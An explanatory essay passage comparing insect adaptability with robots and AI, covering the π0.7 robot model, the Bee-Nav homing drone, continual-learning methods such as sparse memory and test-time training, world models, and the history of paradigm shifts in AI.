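The main experiments with π0.7 moved it between robots but did not damage any of them. The closest case to damage was putting a shirt in a bag. People had recorded the task on a two-armed robot, which held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. The model then did it with a single larger arm, which picked up the shirt and placed it inside. But the training data included other tasks on larger arms of this type, whereas an insect that loses a leg has no records from other five-legged insects to learn from.

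The clearest evidence on how robots cope with damage comes from walking robots. Schilling and colleagues describe how Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) prepared a six-legged robot by evolving a large collection of gaits.

1. Six numbers described each gait, one for the share of time that each leg spent on the ground.
2. For each region of this six-number space, an evolutionary search looked for the controller that walked best. Each controller had 36 adjustable settings.
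3. When the robot lost a leg, it tried different gaits from the collection and used the results to choose the next one, until it found a gait that worked.

The robot could therefore adapt without learning to walk again from scratch. But Schilling and colleagues argue that such a controller would fail after a slight change of task, such as walking round a curve instead of straight ahead. The legs' timing changes constantly in a curve, so a stored rhythm, which suits a body that has changed once and then stays the same, works poorly. They call such failures dramatic but report no trial in which the robot attempted a curve and fell or lost its way. Their argument is plausible for this one way of storing gaits, but it does not establish that trained controllers in general fail on curves.

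Engineers could evolve a second collection for curves, but Schilling and colleagues think it naive to expect a new one for every kind of change. They prefer Walknet's separate leg controllers, which cope with both curves and missing legs. But people wrote Walknet's rules by hand, so Schilling and colleagues propose training the controllers by reinforcement learning, which would also let the robot acquire new behaviour.

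Schilling and colleagues find the same weakness in a learned route through a maze. Standard reinforcement learning gives each position a value based on the reward it leads to. If someone blocks a passage on the best route, every value that depended on that passage becomes misleading, and the system may have overwritten what it had learned about the slower routes. An animal with some knowledge of the maze can take another path. Methods that learn a model of the world and plan with it address part of this problem, though they doubt that one model of everything would learn fast enough.

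### A drone that learns its way home

Many insect-inspired robots navigate by route following, storing views on the way out and using them to retrace their path. *Direct learning of home vector direction for insect-inspired robot navigation* (2024) describes two versions. In the snapshot version, the robot moves to make its current view more like a stored one, then goes on to the next. In the familiarity version, it turns towards the most familiar-looking direction. Comparing brightness pixel by pixel can be enough to guide a robot home, according to *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*. The main weaknesses are that the robot can lose the route completely after one wrong turn and that it has to return along the same path, however winding.

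Honey bees usually fly home in a nearly straight line. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a drone system that does the same, returning to a learned place without following a stored route.

1. The drone flies widening loops around its home and takes panoramic pictures. Path integration supplies the direction and distance home for each one.
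2. A small network trains on these pairs until it can estimate the direction and distance from a picture alone.
3. The drone flies off to do its job, then heads straight back by path integration.
4. Near home, the network takes over and corrects the error that has built up. The drone turns in the estimated direction, moves a short way, takes another picture and repeats the process.

In normal conditions, the length of each move in metres is

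0.13 × estimated distance home + 0.1

The drone moves 0.75 metres when it estimates that home is 5 metres away, and 0.23 metres when it estimates 1 metre. The estimates can be rough, because a short enough move still brings the drone closer to home if the direction is wrong by less than 90 degrees. In indoor tests, most direction errors were below 40 degrees.

The network has to learn only a small area around home because path integration brings the drone most of the way back. The drone's position estimate drifted by an average of 0.88 metres over 100 metres. In simulated search flights with similar errors, the learned area had to cover 3.84% of the total flight area, a circle about a fifth as wide, for 99% of returning drones to reach it. Rough estimates of insects' accuracy put the figure at 3.4% for honey bees and 7.6% for desert ants. By this measure, the drone tracks its position about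 as accurately as a honey bee.

Two networks guided the drone in the real flights. The smaller has 868 weights and takes up 3.4 kilobytes. The drone used it on flights of 30 to 110 metres and came within half a metre of home every time. The larger takes up 42.3 kilobytes. The drone used it on flights of 200 to 600 metres at a big outdoor site and got home about 70% of the time. It succeeded in four of five flights in light wind but only two of four in strong wind, which tilted the camera. Its longest outbound flight was 600 metres, and it returned along an almost straight path of 150 metres.

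The memory figures count only the network's weights. Each panoramic picture contains about a million numbers, so at one byte per number, one picture takes up roughly 25 times as much memory as the larger network. Ou and colleagues did most of the training on a laptop after the learning flight. Training on the drone's own small computer also worked, but they tested this only in a 10-by-10-metre indoor arena. The big outdoor site had few nearby landmarks, so they put objects on the ground for the drone to recognise. Bee-Nav can handle only one home location and does not yet start a new learning flight when the surroundings change.

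Bee-Nav copies the bee's strategy more than its brain. Its ordinary neural networks learn by backpropagation, and Ou and colleagues found that a version modelled on the mushroom body did not yet perform as well. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee called the algorithm "interesting but not strikingly original". That judgement counts against treating Bee-Nav as a new paradigm, though it matters little for whether the drone gets home.

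Other robots follow insect biology more closely. Ou and colleagues cite a flying robot that used a model of the insect central complex for path integration and drifted 1.5 metres per 100 metres. A ground robot in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026) decides when to store views, when to return to the nest, and when to stop learning and start foraging. People had steered the learning walks of an earlier ant-inspired robot, Antcar. A robot that decides when it has learned enough is closer to an insect's independence, although its task is still only to find its way home.

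### Marshall and Barron's case against transformer robots

Marshall and Barron argue that robots like π0.7 take the wrong approach. Their first objection is the cost of training. A single training run for a leading language model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a robot then needs further training for its own tasks. Shared collections of robot data tend to cover few tasks.

Marshall and Barron also object to the computing power a robot needs after training. By their figures, even reduced versions of Llama 3.1 can take up 20 to 100 gigabytes of memory. Many small robots can't carry a computer that large, so they have to send pictures wirelessly to a remote one and wait for commands. Marshall and Barron think a robot that depends on such a link is hardly autonomous, especially compared with a bee, which does all its computing in its own brain.

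Their remaining objections concern safety and understanding. Language models sometimes produce confident falsehoods, and a robot that acts on one could hurt someone. They expect people will have to supervise such robots remotely or keep away from them. They also argue that a transformer picks the action with the highest predicted weight and so cannot give a true reason for a mistake. They call the result a "facsimile" of autonomy.

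They would base robots on circuits copied from animal brains and could accept transformers as one component, for instance to handle language. Marshall's shares in Opteran give him a financial interest in this conclusion. Kahn (2022), in *Why honeybees may be the key to better robots and drones*, quotes Opteran's chief executive as saying that its navigation system needs 1 kilobyte, while standard mapping needs 5 to 250 megabytes per square metre. Much of the technology was still secret at the time, so outsiders could not easily check the claim. Bee-Nav supports the general point better because its methods and flight results are published.

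Large robot models meet some of these objections better than others. π0.7 has about an eightieth as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 model. At 16 bits per weight, it needs about 10 gigabytes, and the optional image model, with 14 billion weights, would add another 28. This is much less than Marshall and Barron feared for the largest models, but still more than 200,000 times the size of Bee-Nav's larger network. The comparison is partly unfair because π0.7 can do tasks that Bee-Nav can't, such as folding a shirt.

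Delay is also less of a problem than it was. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 to work smoothly with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. A kitchen robot can tolerate that, but a drone flying at 4 metres a second covers almost a metre in that time. Marshall and Barron's objection therefore remains strong for small, fast machines but is fairly weak for a plugged-in robot arm.

Training cost matters less for adaptability than they suggest. One expensive training run can serve many robots and tasks, so it matters more how much additional training a robot needs for something new. The shirt-folding result is good evidence against their view that transformers are unreliable outside the training set, at least when the new situation combines familiar parts. But a robot that fails 20% to 40% of the time on unfamiliar tasks still needs supervision. The written steps and goal pictures also let a person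 check which step π0.7 is attempting, though they don't show why it chose that step.

### Which insect abilities machines have matched

The table compares the insect abilities described earlier with the closest machine results.

| Insect ability | Closest machine result | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a few experiences what signals reward or harm | Picture classifiers and language models that learn from a few examples | Software, without a body |
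| Revising an association while keeping other memories | Language models, while the events remain in their input or notes | Software; lasting memory is weaker |
| Keeping track of the way home | Bee-Nav | Real flights of up to 600 metres |
| Learning places and taking shortcuts | Bee-Nav for one home; central complex models for shortcuts | Real flights for homing; simulation only for shortcuts |
| Adjusting to rough ground or injury | Six-legged robots with local rules or a collection of gaits | Real robots, for walking |
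| Moving in order to see better | The simulated bee that scans patterns | Simulation only |
| Choosing quickly on incomplete evidence | The cautious decision rule fitted to bees | Simulation only |
| Learning a task by watching another animal | No close match; π0.7 learns from human videos during training and from spoken-style coaching afterwards | Real robots, but with retraining |
| Using a familiar object in a new way | π0.7 with unfamiliar appliances | Real robots, usually with a person choosing the goal or steps |

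Robots come closest to matching insects at keeping track of the way home. A physical robot does this about as accurately as a bee, though bees forage up to several kilometres from the hive. Walking robots also come close in coping with injury, but their success is little evidence that robots could cope with a damaged wing or gripper. Robots are furthest from matching insects on the last two abilities. π0.7 can use an unfamiliar appliance, but a person tells it what to achieve, whereas the bumblebees rolled the ball under the flower without instructions.

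Neither π0.7 nor Bee-Nav comes close to combining everything on the list. Adding Bee-Nav's network to a robot running π0.7 would take almost no extra memory, but it would be difficult to decide which of the two should control the robot at each moment. Marshall and Barron describe how the bee's central complex combines information about where things are, what the bee has learned about them and what its body needs, and resolves conflicts between goals. A robot would need something that does the same if, for example, its battery ran low and the wind rose when its job was half finished.

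## The conceptual advances that have been proposed

Researchers who think scaling alone won't make AI as adaptable as an insect disagree about what is missing. The four most common proposals are to let a model's weights change safely during use, give it a learned model of the world to plan with, have it learn mainly from its own experience, and copy more of how animal brains work. All four exist in some working form, though mostly in small models or narrow tests.

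### Changing the weights during use

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, describes continual learning with a formula that amounts to

(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience)

U is the update procedure, and "notes" means everything a system keeps outside its weights. A deployed language model usually changes only its notes. The methods below change the weights, so they have to deal with catastrophic forgetting.

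#### Sparse memory

One way to protect old knowledge is to change very few weights when a model learns a new fact. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a language model of about 1.3 billion weights, replacing part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. Each token reads only a few dozen slots, so most slots have nothing to do with most text.

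1. The model reads the fact, and a program counts how often it uses each slot.
2. The program scores each slot by how specific it is to the new fact.
3. Training changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else fixed.

The score is

share of reads on the new text × log((B + 1) ÷ (b + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches in which the model read the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the reads. If the model also read the first slot in 999 of the ordinary batches and the second in only 9, the first scores about 0.00001 and the second about 0.046. The second slot is much safer to change because little else depends on it.

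Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, changing only a few of its connections at a time. Its score on a separate question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training changed all the weights of an ordinary model and 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on instead. The fly's mushroom body also limits forgetting by changing few connections at a time. But the model saw each fact in dozens of different wordings, and it is easier to make a model remember a fact than acquire a skill.

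*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory slots to already-trained language models and again reported fast learning with little forgetting. It also found that the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the task, so the method reduces the trade-off but does not remove it.

#### Learning while reading

In test-time training, a model trains on its own input. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used it to help a transformer read long texts. A standard transformer looks back at every earlier token, which costs more and more as the text grows. Theirs looks back over only about 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens, it also updates some of its weights by predicting the text it has just read:

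new W = old W − η × (average gradient of the loss over those tokens)

The gradient is the same quantity that backpropagation calculates in ordinary training. Only the last quarter of the layers change, and each of these has a second, fixed block beside it to preserve older knowledge.

Tandon and colleagues trained a model to find starting weights that would predict well after being updated, whereas ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates. In a small trial, updating a model that lacked this preparation barely helped.

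With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times faster. But it found a pass key hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the transformer. A similar model that never updated its weights succeeded 7% of the time, so the updates helped with the general content of a text but not with exact details. The model also returns to the same starting weights for each new text, so it adapts within one document but does not build up knowledge over a lifetime, which is the harder part of continual learning.

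Changing more of the weights would take a lot of computation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating all the weights once on a 100,000-token text takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. It proposes changing only the weights that determine what the model looks for in the text.

#### Memories that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe a transformer as having memory at two extreme speeds: its attention, which draws on earlier tokens, responds to every new token, while its weights never change after training. Their model, Hope, adds a chain of memory blocks that update at speeds in between. The fast blocks adapt quickly but also forget quickly, while the slow ones keep knowledge for longer. When a fast block loses something, a slower one that still holds it can partly restore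 it.

In one test, a model had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and then translate both into English. With ordinary in-context learning, it translated much worse than when it learned each language separately. A version of Hope with three extra memory levels recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

Hope also averaged higher on general tests of language and common sense, with 58.0% against 53.4% for a standard transformer when each had about 1.3 billion weights. The transformer was still better at picking out details from documents, scoring 67.3% on one test to Hope's 41.9%. These models are some 300 times smaller than the largest Llama 3.1, so it is uncertain whether Hope's advantages would last at that size.

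Behrouz and colleagues call nested learning a new paradigm, but they also converted existing Llama 3 models to it by replacing some of the blocks and training on another 15 billion tokens. A company could try the idea without training a new model from scratch, so it looks more like a repair to the transformer than a replacement for it.

#### Models that teach themselves

A still smaller departure is to train a model's weights on what it learns in context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a demonstration of the task in its input. The student attempts the task, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's, so that the model can later do the task without the demonstration. Because the student trains on its own attempts, its behaviour changes less than if it copied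 an expert's answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that a single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a related method to programming problems and reports a better balance between new learning and forgetting than with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Both methods keep the transformer and most of the usual training process.

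A model can also edit its own weights directly. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that researchers at six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and some practice maths problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight reported sessions the model undid its edit, and three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The work was a preprint, and no one was known to have replicated it.

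### Predicting the results of actions

Yann LeCun has long argued that machines need a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, which they can use to plan.

1. A network reduces what the camera sees to a compact description, s.
2. A second network predicts how an action a would change it: s′ = f(s, a).
3. A planner tries out many sequences of actions in this predictor and finds one whose predicted outcome is close to the goal.
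4. The machine carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

The machine needs only a new goal to attempt a new task, so it may not need retraining. The proposal is therefore relevant to adaptability as well as skill.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026) argue that the whole field should aim for adaptability. They want systems that can learn to outdo people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't, and they would measure progress by how quickly a system learns. This differs slightly from Chollet's measure, which accounts for how much experience a system needs. A machine that masters a task in an hour by rehearsing it a million times in simulation learns quickly but needs a great deal of experience.

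Some researchers argue that fast learning depends on strong assumptions about the world, which a machine can acquire through self-supervised learning, by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled data. They propose that the machine predict compact descriptions instead of pixels, because much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. A robot crossing a garden, for example, does not need to know where each leaf will be a second later.

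The paper contains no experiments, so the evidence must come from other work. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a world model that LeCun helped to develop, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it in laboratories absent from those recordings picked up unfamiliar objects and moved them elsewhere in 65 to 80% of attempts. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, practised the game *Minecraft* entirely inside a world model learned from recordings. It obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but in fewer than 1% of attempts.

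On unfamiliar tasks, V-JEPA 2's results are close to those of π0.7, the household robot model, though V-JEPA 2's tasks were simpler. The two approaches also overlap, since the image model that supplies π0.7 with goal pictures is a limited kind of world model.

#### The argument from accumulating errors

Goldfeder and colleagues repeat LeCun's main objection to systems that produce their output one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is

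(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a run of 100 tokens is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a run of 500 less than 1% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. A model that checks its work and corrects its mistakes can do much better, and GPT-6 Astra could hardly have finished almost every game in ARC-AGI-3 if it could never recover from early mistakes. Errors also accumulate in world models, because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state. Observing the surroundings again after every action limits this accumulation, as it does for the Bee-Nav drone. Accumulating errors are therefore a reason to check often, whatever the machine's design.

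#### Specialised but adaptable

Planning also takes much more computation as the number of choices grows. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million possible sequences. Goldfeder and colleagues give this as one reason to build specialized systems, which can ignore most of the possibilities because they deal with fewer kinds of problem. They would not expect the same system to be the best at both predicting how proteins fold and doing laundry.

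Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejects the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is specialised. He argues that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of these and can do only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. The bee fits their view, because it adapts quickly to new flowers and places although few people would call its intelligence general. A machine may therefore not need general intelligence to be as adaptable as a bee.

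### Learning from the system's own experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that training on human writing limits machines to what people already know. They want agents that act over long periods and learn mainly from the results of their actions. Rewards would come from measurable events in the world instead of a person's opinion of each answer. A health assistant, for example, might earn a reward when its user's resting heart rate improves.

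Much of what Silver and Sutton propose is already normal practice. Companies train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but this training usually stops before release. Silver and Sutton's agents would keep learning from their own experience, as animals do.

Some agents with fixed weights already learn a little as they work. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent kept an external memory of whether its work had succeeded and what corrections it had received. With the language model Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look up documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

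*Continual Learning Exam* is more demanding. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each with five assignments that draw on earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes as it goes. The best system, which ran on Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. A second attempt with feedback raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points.

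Such scores are hard to interpret as a measure of learning. A system that learned nothing but had a steady 75% chance of passing any assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and finish about 24% of the tasks, which is almost the same as the headline results. Comparing each agent with a copy whose notes had been erased would give better evidence of how much it had learned.

Learning from experience can also be very slow. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*, began by imitating 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each amount to more than 18 years of continuous play. By one count, it then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A bee has only a few weeks to learn, and one mistake with a spider can kill it. Learning from experience will therefore not make a machine as adaptable as an insect unless something else,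 such as a world model or good inborn structure, reduces the number of attempts it needs.

*Continual Learning Exam* also ranks agents by how much control they have over their own learning. At the lowest of its five levels, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from, when it updates and how it keeps the result. At the highest, the agent chooses its own research problems. Present systems follow fixed rules but are beginning to make some of these choices themselves. A fly might not rank much higher, since evolution fixed most of its rules for learning. An animal can therefore adapt well without much control over how it learns.

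### Taking structure from animal brains

Zador and colleagues think that most of the work of building general AI is matching animals' sensory and physical abilities, and that reaching human intelligence from there would take considerably less work. Their embodied Turing test is meant to organise that work by species. Researchers would start with simple abilities that almost all animals share, such as moving towards food and away from danger. They would then add memory for places, the weighing of rewards against threats, and finer control of the body.

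AI could also borrow design principles from animals. One is partial autonomy, in which lower parts of a control system keep working without instructions from above, as the leg controllers in Walknet do. Another is turning slow planning into fast habit. An animal may have to work out a movement at first and later perform it almost automatically. Self-distillation does something similar when it moves a skill from a model's input into its weights.

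History gives this approach some support. Studies of the cat's visual system inspired the networks that transformed image recognition, and research on animal learning inspired reinforcement learning. Zador and colleagues concede that the first took decades to produce results, which they blame partly on how few people knew both neuroscience and AI.

The embodied Turing test has a weakness as a measure of adaptability, because a simulated fly that walks perfectly could do well in many trials without learning anything. Zador and colleagues would also let research groups test continual learning and memory over a lifetime, which would reveal more about adaptability than testing for a realistic walk.

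#### Wiring maps and simulated flies

A more literal approach is to copy an insect's brain connection by connection. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model of an adult fruit fly's brain from biologists' map of its wiring, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. When they activated the model's taste neurons for sugar or water, it correctly predicted neurons that help a real fly start feeding. The model was not trained on feeding, so the wiring alone carries a good deal of information about behaviour.

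The following year, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed simulation of the fly's body that walks and flies much as real flies do in recordings. But they controlled it with ordinary neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, not with the fly's own wiring.

Neither simulation learns as a fly does. Shiu's model has connections of fixed strength, so it could not learn to avoid a smell paired with a shock. A wiring map records which neurons connect, but not how each connection changes with experience. Researchers would have to add learning rules from other experiments, such as those on the mushroom body.

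A close copy of the insect brain may also be unnecessary, since Bee-Nav worked better with an ordinary network than with one modelled on the mushroom body. Still, emulation has an advantage over the other proposals, because the brain it aims to reproduce already exists and works.

### One advance or several

The third premise is that matching an insect will take several distinct advances. The four proposals address different questions and overlap a good deal, so they may support this premise less than they seem to. Continual learning is about when a system learns, learning from experience is about where its data comes from, and a world model is one thing it might learn. Brain research, the fourth, is a source of ideas for the other three. Behrouz and colleagues, for instance, cite brain waves of different frequencies as a motivation for memory at different speeds. The authors also overlap,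 since LeCun signed both Zador's paper and Goldfeder's.

A single machine could combine all three approaches. It would act, compare the result with its world model's prediction, and correct the model immediately. Researchers might call this one new paradigm or a combination of three old ones.

The components can also work separately. Tandon's model updates its weights but takes no actions, while Dreamer 4 plans its actions with a world model but stops learning after training. This is fair evidence that the problems are distinct, but weaker evidence that each needs its own breakthrough, because progress on one may make the others easier. For example, a good world model reduces how much real experience a system needs.

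### Six unsolved problems

A list from an online debate about when human-level AI will arrive divides the work differently, into six research problems. Its author says that scaling will not solve them and that language models have made no progress on any of them. The table lists each problem alongside later results.

| Problem | How later results bear on it |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning: breaking a job into smaller jobs | Partly weakened: π0.7 can produce its own steps for a new job, after coaching and retraining |
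| Continual learning | Partly weakened: small models learn new facts with much less forgetting, and agents improve by keeping notes |
| Learning from video | Partly weakened: V-JEPA 2 learned from video and then guided robots |
| Data efficiency: learning from few examples | Much weakened for new rules that a model meets in its input, but hardly for training |
| Generalisation: coping with the unfamiliar | Much weakened by ARC-AGI-3, less so by robots |
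| Reliability | Least weakened: robots still fail often on unfamiliar tasks |

The claim that there has been no progress can no longer be defended. It relied partly on systems trained for one purpose, such as an image classifier that needed 1,000 photographs of bananas to recognise 91% of them. Even the 2019 vision model in Shor's bee comparison needed only a few pictures to learn a new category.

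The entry on reliability is the most convincing. A robot that completes each step of a job 80% of the time will finish five steps in a row about a third of the time. But the list is about human-level AI, and insects are not especially reliable either, as the bees in Zhang's maze showed. To match a bee, a machine needs continual learning and data efficiency more than reliability.

### Whether an imitator can become a continual learner

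Most of a language model's knowledge comes from learning to continue human writing, which is a kind of imitation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues that a system trained this way cannot simply be turned into a continual learner.

Suppose engineers record someone practising a difficult game for a year and train a network to copy the moves. The network may learn to play like a beginner, an expert or anyone in between, but it has not copied the process by which the player learned. The player then takes up a second game that nobody has recorded. A year of practice would change the connections in the player's brain, and the player's later moves would depend on those changes. To copy those moves with fixed weights, the network would have to work out from its input what a whole year of learning would produce.

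Defenders of present methods can reply that imitation already produces some ability to learn, citing in-context learning and the ARC-AGI-3 scores. This is a good answer for learning that takes minutes or hours, but a weaker one for a skill that takes a year, because the record of a year's practice may not fit in the model's input. One participant in a separate online debate noted that people working on a long task tend to succeed more often as time passes, whereas AI models' success levels off. We would expect this difference if people were learning as they worked and the models were not.

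Another reply is that models need not learn by imitation alone. Test-time training and self-distillation let a model trained on human text keep learning. These methods are consistent with Byrnes's point that copying an expert does not supply the learning process, but they suggest that engineers can add one to an existing model. The evidence so far covers fairly short runs of learning, so it does not show that such a model could keep improving for years.

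Byrnes's argument is also stronger for human experts than for insects. A foraging insect must learn smells, colours, places and routes over a few weeks, and much of that might fit in a model's input or notes. Skilled movement is the main exception, because it is hard to record well in notes.

### How far back the new method would branch

People who agree that AI needs a new paradigm may have very different changes in mind. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the history of AI as a family tree and suggests that they should say how far back their new method would branch off. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots from 2022 and models that reason at length from 2024. A new system shares a recent ancestor with today's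 chatbots if it keeps most of their design, and a distant one if it keeps only the basic idea of a neural network.

According to Alexander, LeCun would build on deep learning but not on language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too.

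He does not place the individual methods on his tree, but their designs suggest where they belong.

| Proposal | Latest ancestor shared with today's chatbots |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights with better notes | Reasoning models |
| Self-distillation, or more reinforcement learning on a language model's own attempts | Chatbots |
| Sparse memory and test-time training | The transformer |
| Hope | The transformer if attention stays, deep learning if a new memory replaces it |
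| World models with planning | Deep learning, though V-JEPA 2 uses transformers as components |
| Agents that learn from experience without human text | Deep learning |
| Brain-inspired modules trained by backpropagation | Deep learning |
| Emulation of a fly's brain | Neural networks |

Most of the methods for changing weights during use would alter relatively little of present systems. If one of them is enough, people who call for a new paradigm and people who expect present systems to keep improving may be describing the same machine. World models would be a larger change, but they could still use the same chips, training methods and much of the same data. Only emulation would replace nearly everything except the neural network.

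The tree is a better guide to how much existing work a new method could reuse than to how hard the method is to find. Sparse memory changes only one layer of a transformer, yet researchers had known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989. Alexander also uses the dates on his tree to estimate the wait for the next paradigm, which assumes that advances will keep coming at a similar rate.

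## How earlier changes of paradigm in AI came about

Neural networks date from the 1950s, but most AI researchers did not adopt them until after 2012. Other changes of method in AI also relied on ideas that were already decades old. If the next change follows this pattern, the method that makes machines as adaptable as insects may already have been published. Four changes show how far the pattern holds: from written rules to statistics, from hand-designed image features to deep learning, from separate training for every task to pre-training on text, and from imitating text to practising reasoning.

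### From written rules to statistics

An expert system applies rules that programmers have collected from specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help diagnose blood infections, had about 600 rules. By the early 1980s companies were selling expert systems for many purposes, and in 1981 Japan launched a ten-year, $850 million computing project that emphasised AI. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes that rule-based AI was less successful at recognising speech and patterns and at common-sense reasoning. Rules for recognising speech are hard to collect because, although a doctor can explain why she suspects an infection, nobody can write down how they tell "bat" from "pat" in a noisy room.

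Statistical methods estimate such things from examples. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM applied them to translation. Given a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is how likely e is to occur in English, and the second is how likely f is as a translation of e. Suppose that "the house blue" and "the blue house" score equally on the second term for "la maison bleue", but "the blue house" has a word order that is a thousand times more common in English text. The program then chooses "the blue house", although nobody gave it a rule about adjectives. It learned which words correspond from more than a million pairs of English and French sentences in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

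The idea dated from 1949, when the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that computers could treat translation as code-breaking, but he had neither fast enough machines nor large collections of translated text. Speech researchers adopted statistical methods before translation researchers did. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a 1970s competition, sponsored by the American military research agency DARPA, in which statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods then took decades to dominate language processing as a whole, and Google moved most of its translation service from rules to statistics only in 2007.

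Many translation specialists had ruled out a change to statistical methods. In 1988, one referee of an IBM paper wrote that the field had known since 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science".

### The perceptron's fall and return

Neural networks competed with written rules from the start. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, funded by the US Navy, developed the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights. A simplified perceptron with inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reaches a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

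Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that neural networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain tasks. The best-known example is outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

- Inputs of 0 and 0 must give 0, so t is greater than 0.
- Inputs of 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ is at least t.
- Inputs of 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ is at least t.
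- Inputs of 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ is less than t.

The second and third conditions make w₁ + w₂ at least 2t, which contradicts the fourth. So no weights can do the task, however long the training or fast the computer. The strong form of the case against scaling requires a limit like this, which more computation could not overcome. But a fairly small change, adding a second layer, was enough to overcome it. One unit can then detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output can subtract the second signal from the first.

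At the time, nobody in the field had a good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only one layer, and their claim that adding layers would not help was an "intuitive judgement". Many readers still took the book's conclusions to apply to all neural networks, and most AI research on them stopped.

Backpropagation solved the training problem. A perceptron's units switch abruptly between 0 and 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show how to adjust the weight. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed units whose output varies smoothly, which makes it possible to trace errors back through the layers. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and that Minsky called it unpromising. His thesis committee did not think a paper on training neural networks was enough for a PhD, so he applied the method to political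 forecasting. He tried again to get support in 1981 and failed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation for neural networks, and researchers took it up.

Minsky and Papert disagreed about whether backpropagation could have succeeded earlier. Minsky remembered Werbos's idea, but said it needed about 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow. Papert thought anyone could have run the small demonstrations of 1986 in 1970, though nobody would have paid for the work. He is probably right about the demonstrations, since they ran on small computers. Backpropagation may therefore have been delayed mainly because too few people were willing to listen, though networks large enough to be useful still required faster computers.

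Olazaran attributes the perceptron's defeat to its rivals' advantages in allies, funding and access to computers. The rival researchers worked at DARPA-funded centres with the best digital machines, whereas much early neural network hardware was analogue and going out of fashion. But he starts from the theory that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific dispute ends, so his study is a poor test of whether it explains this one. It also contains evidence for a technical explanation, because well before Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out, neural network researchers had tried and failed to train networks with several layers.

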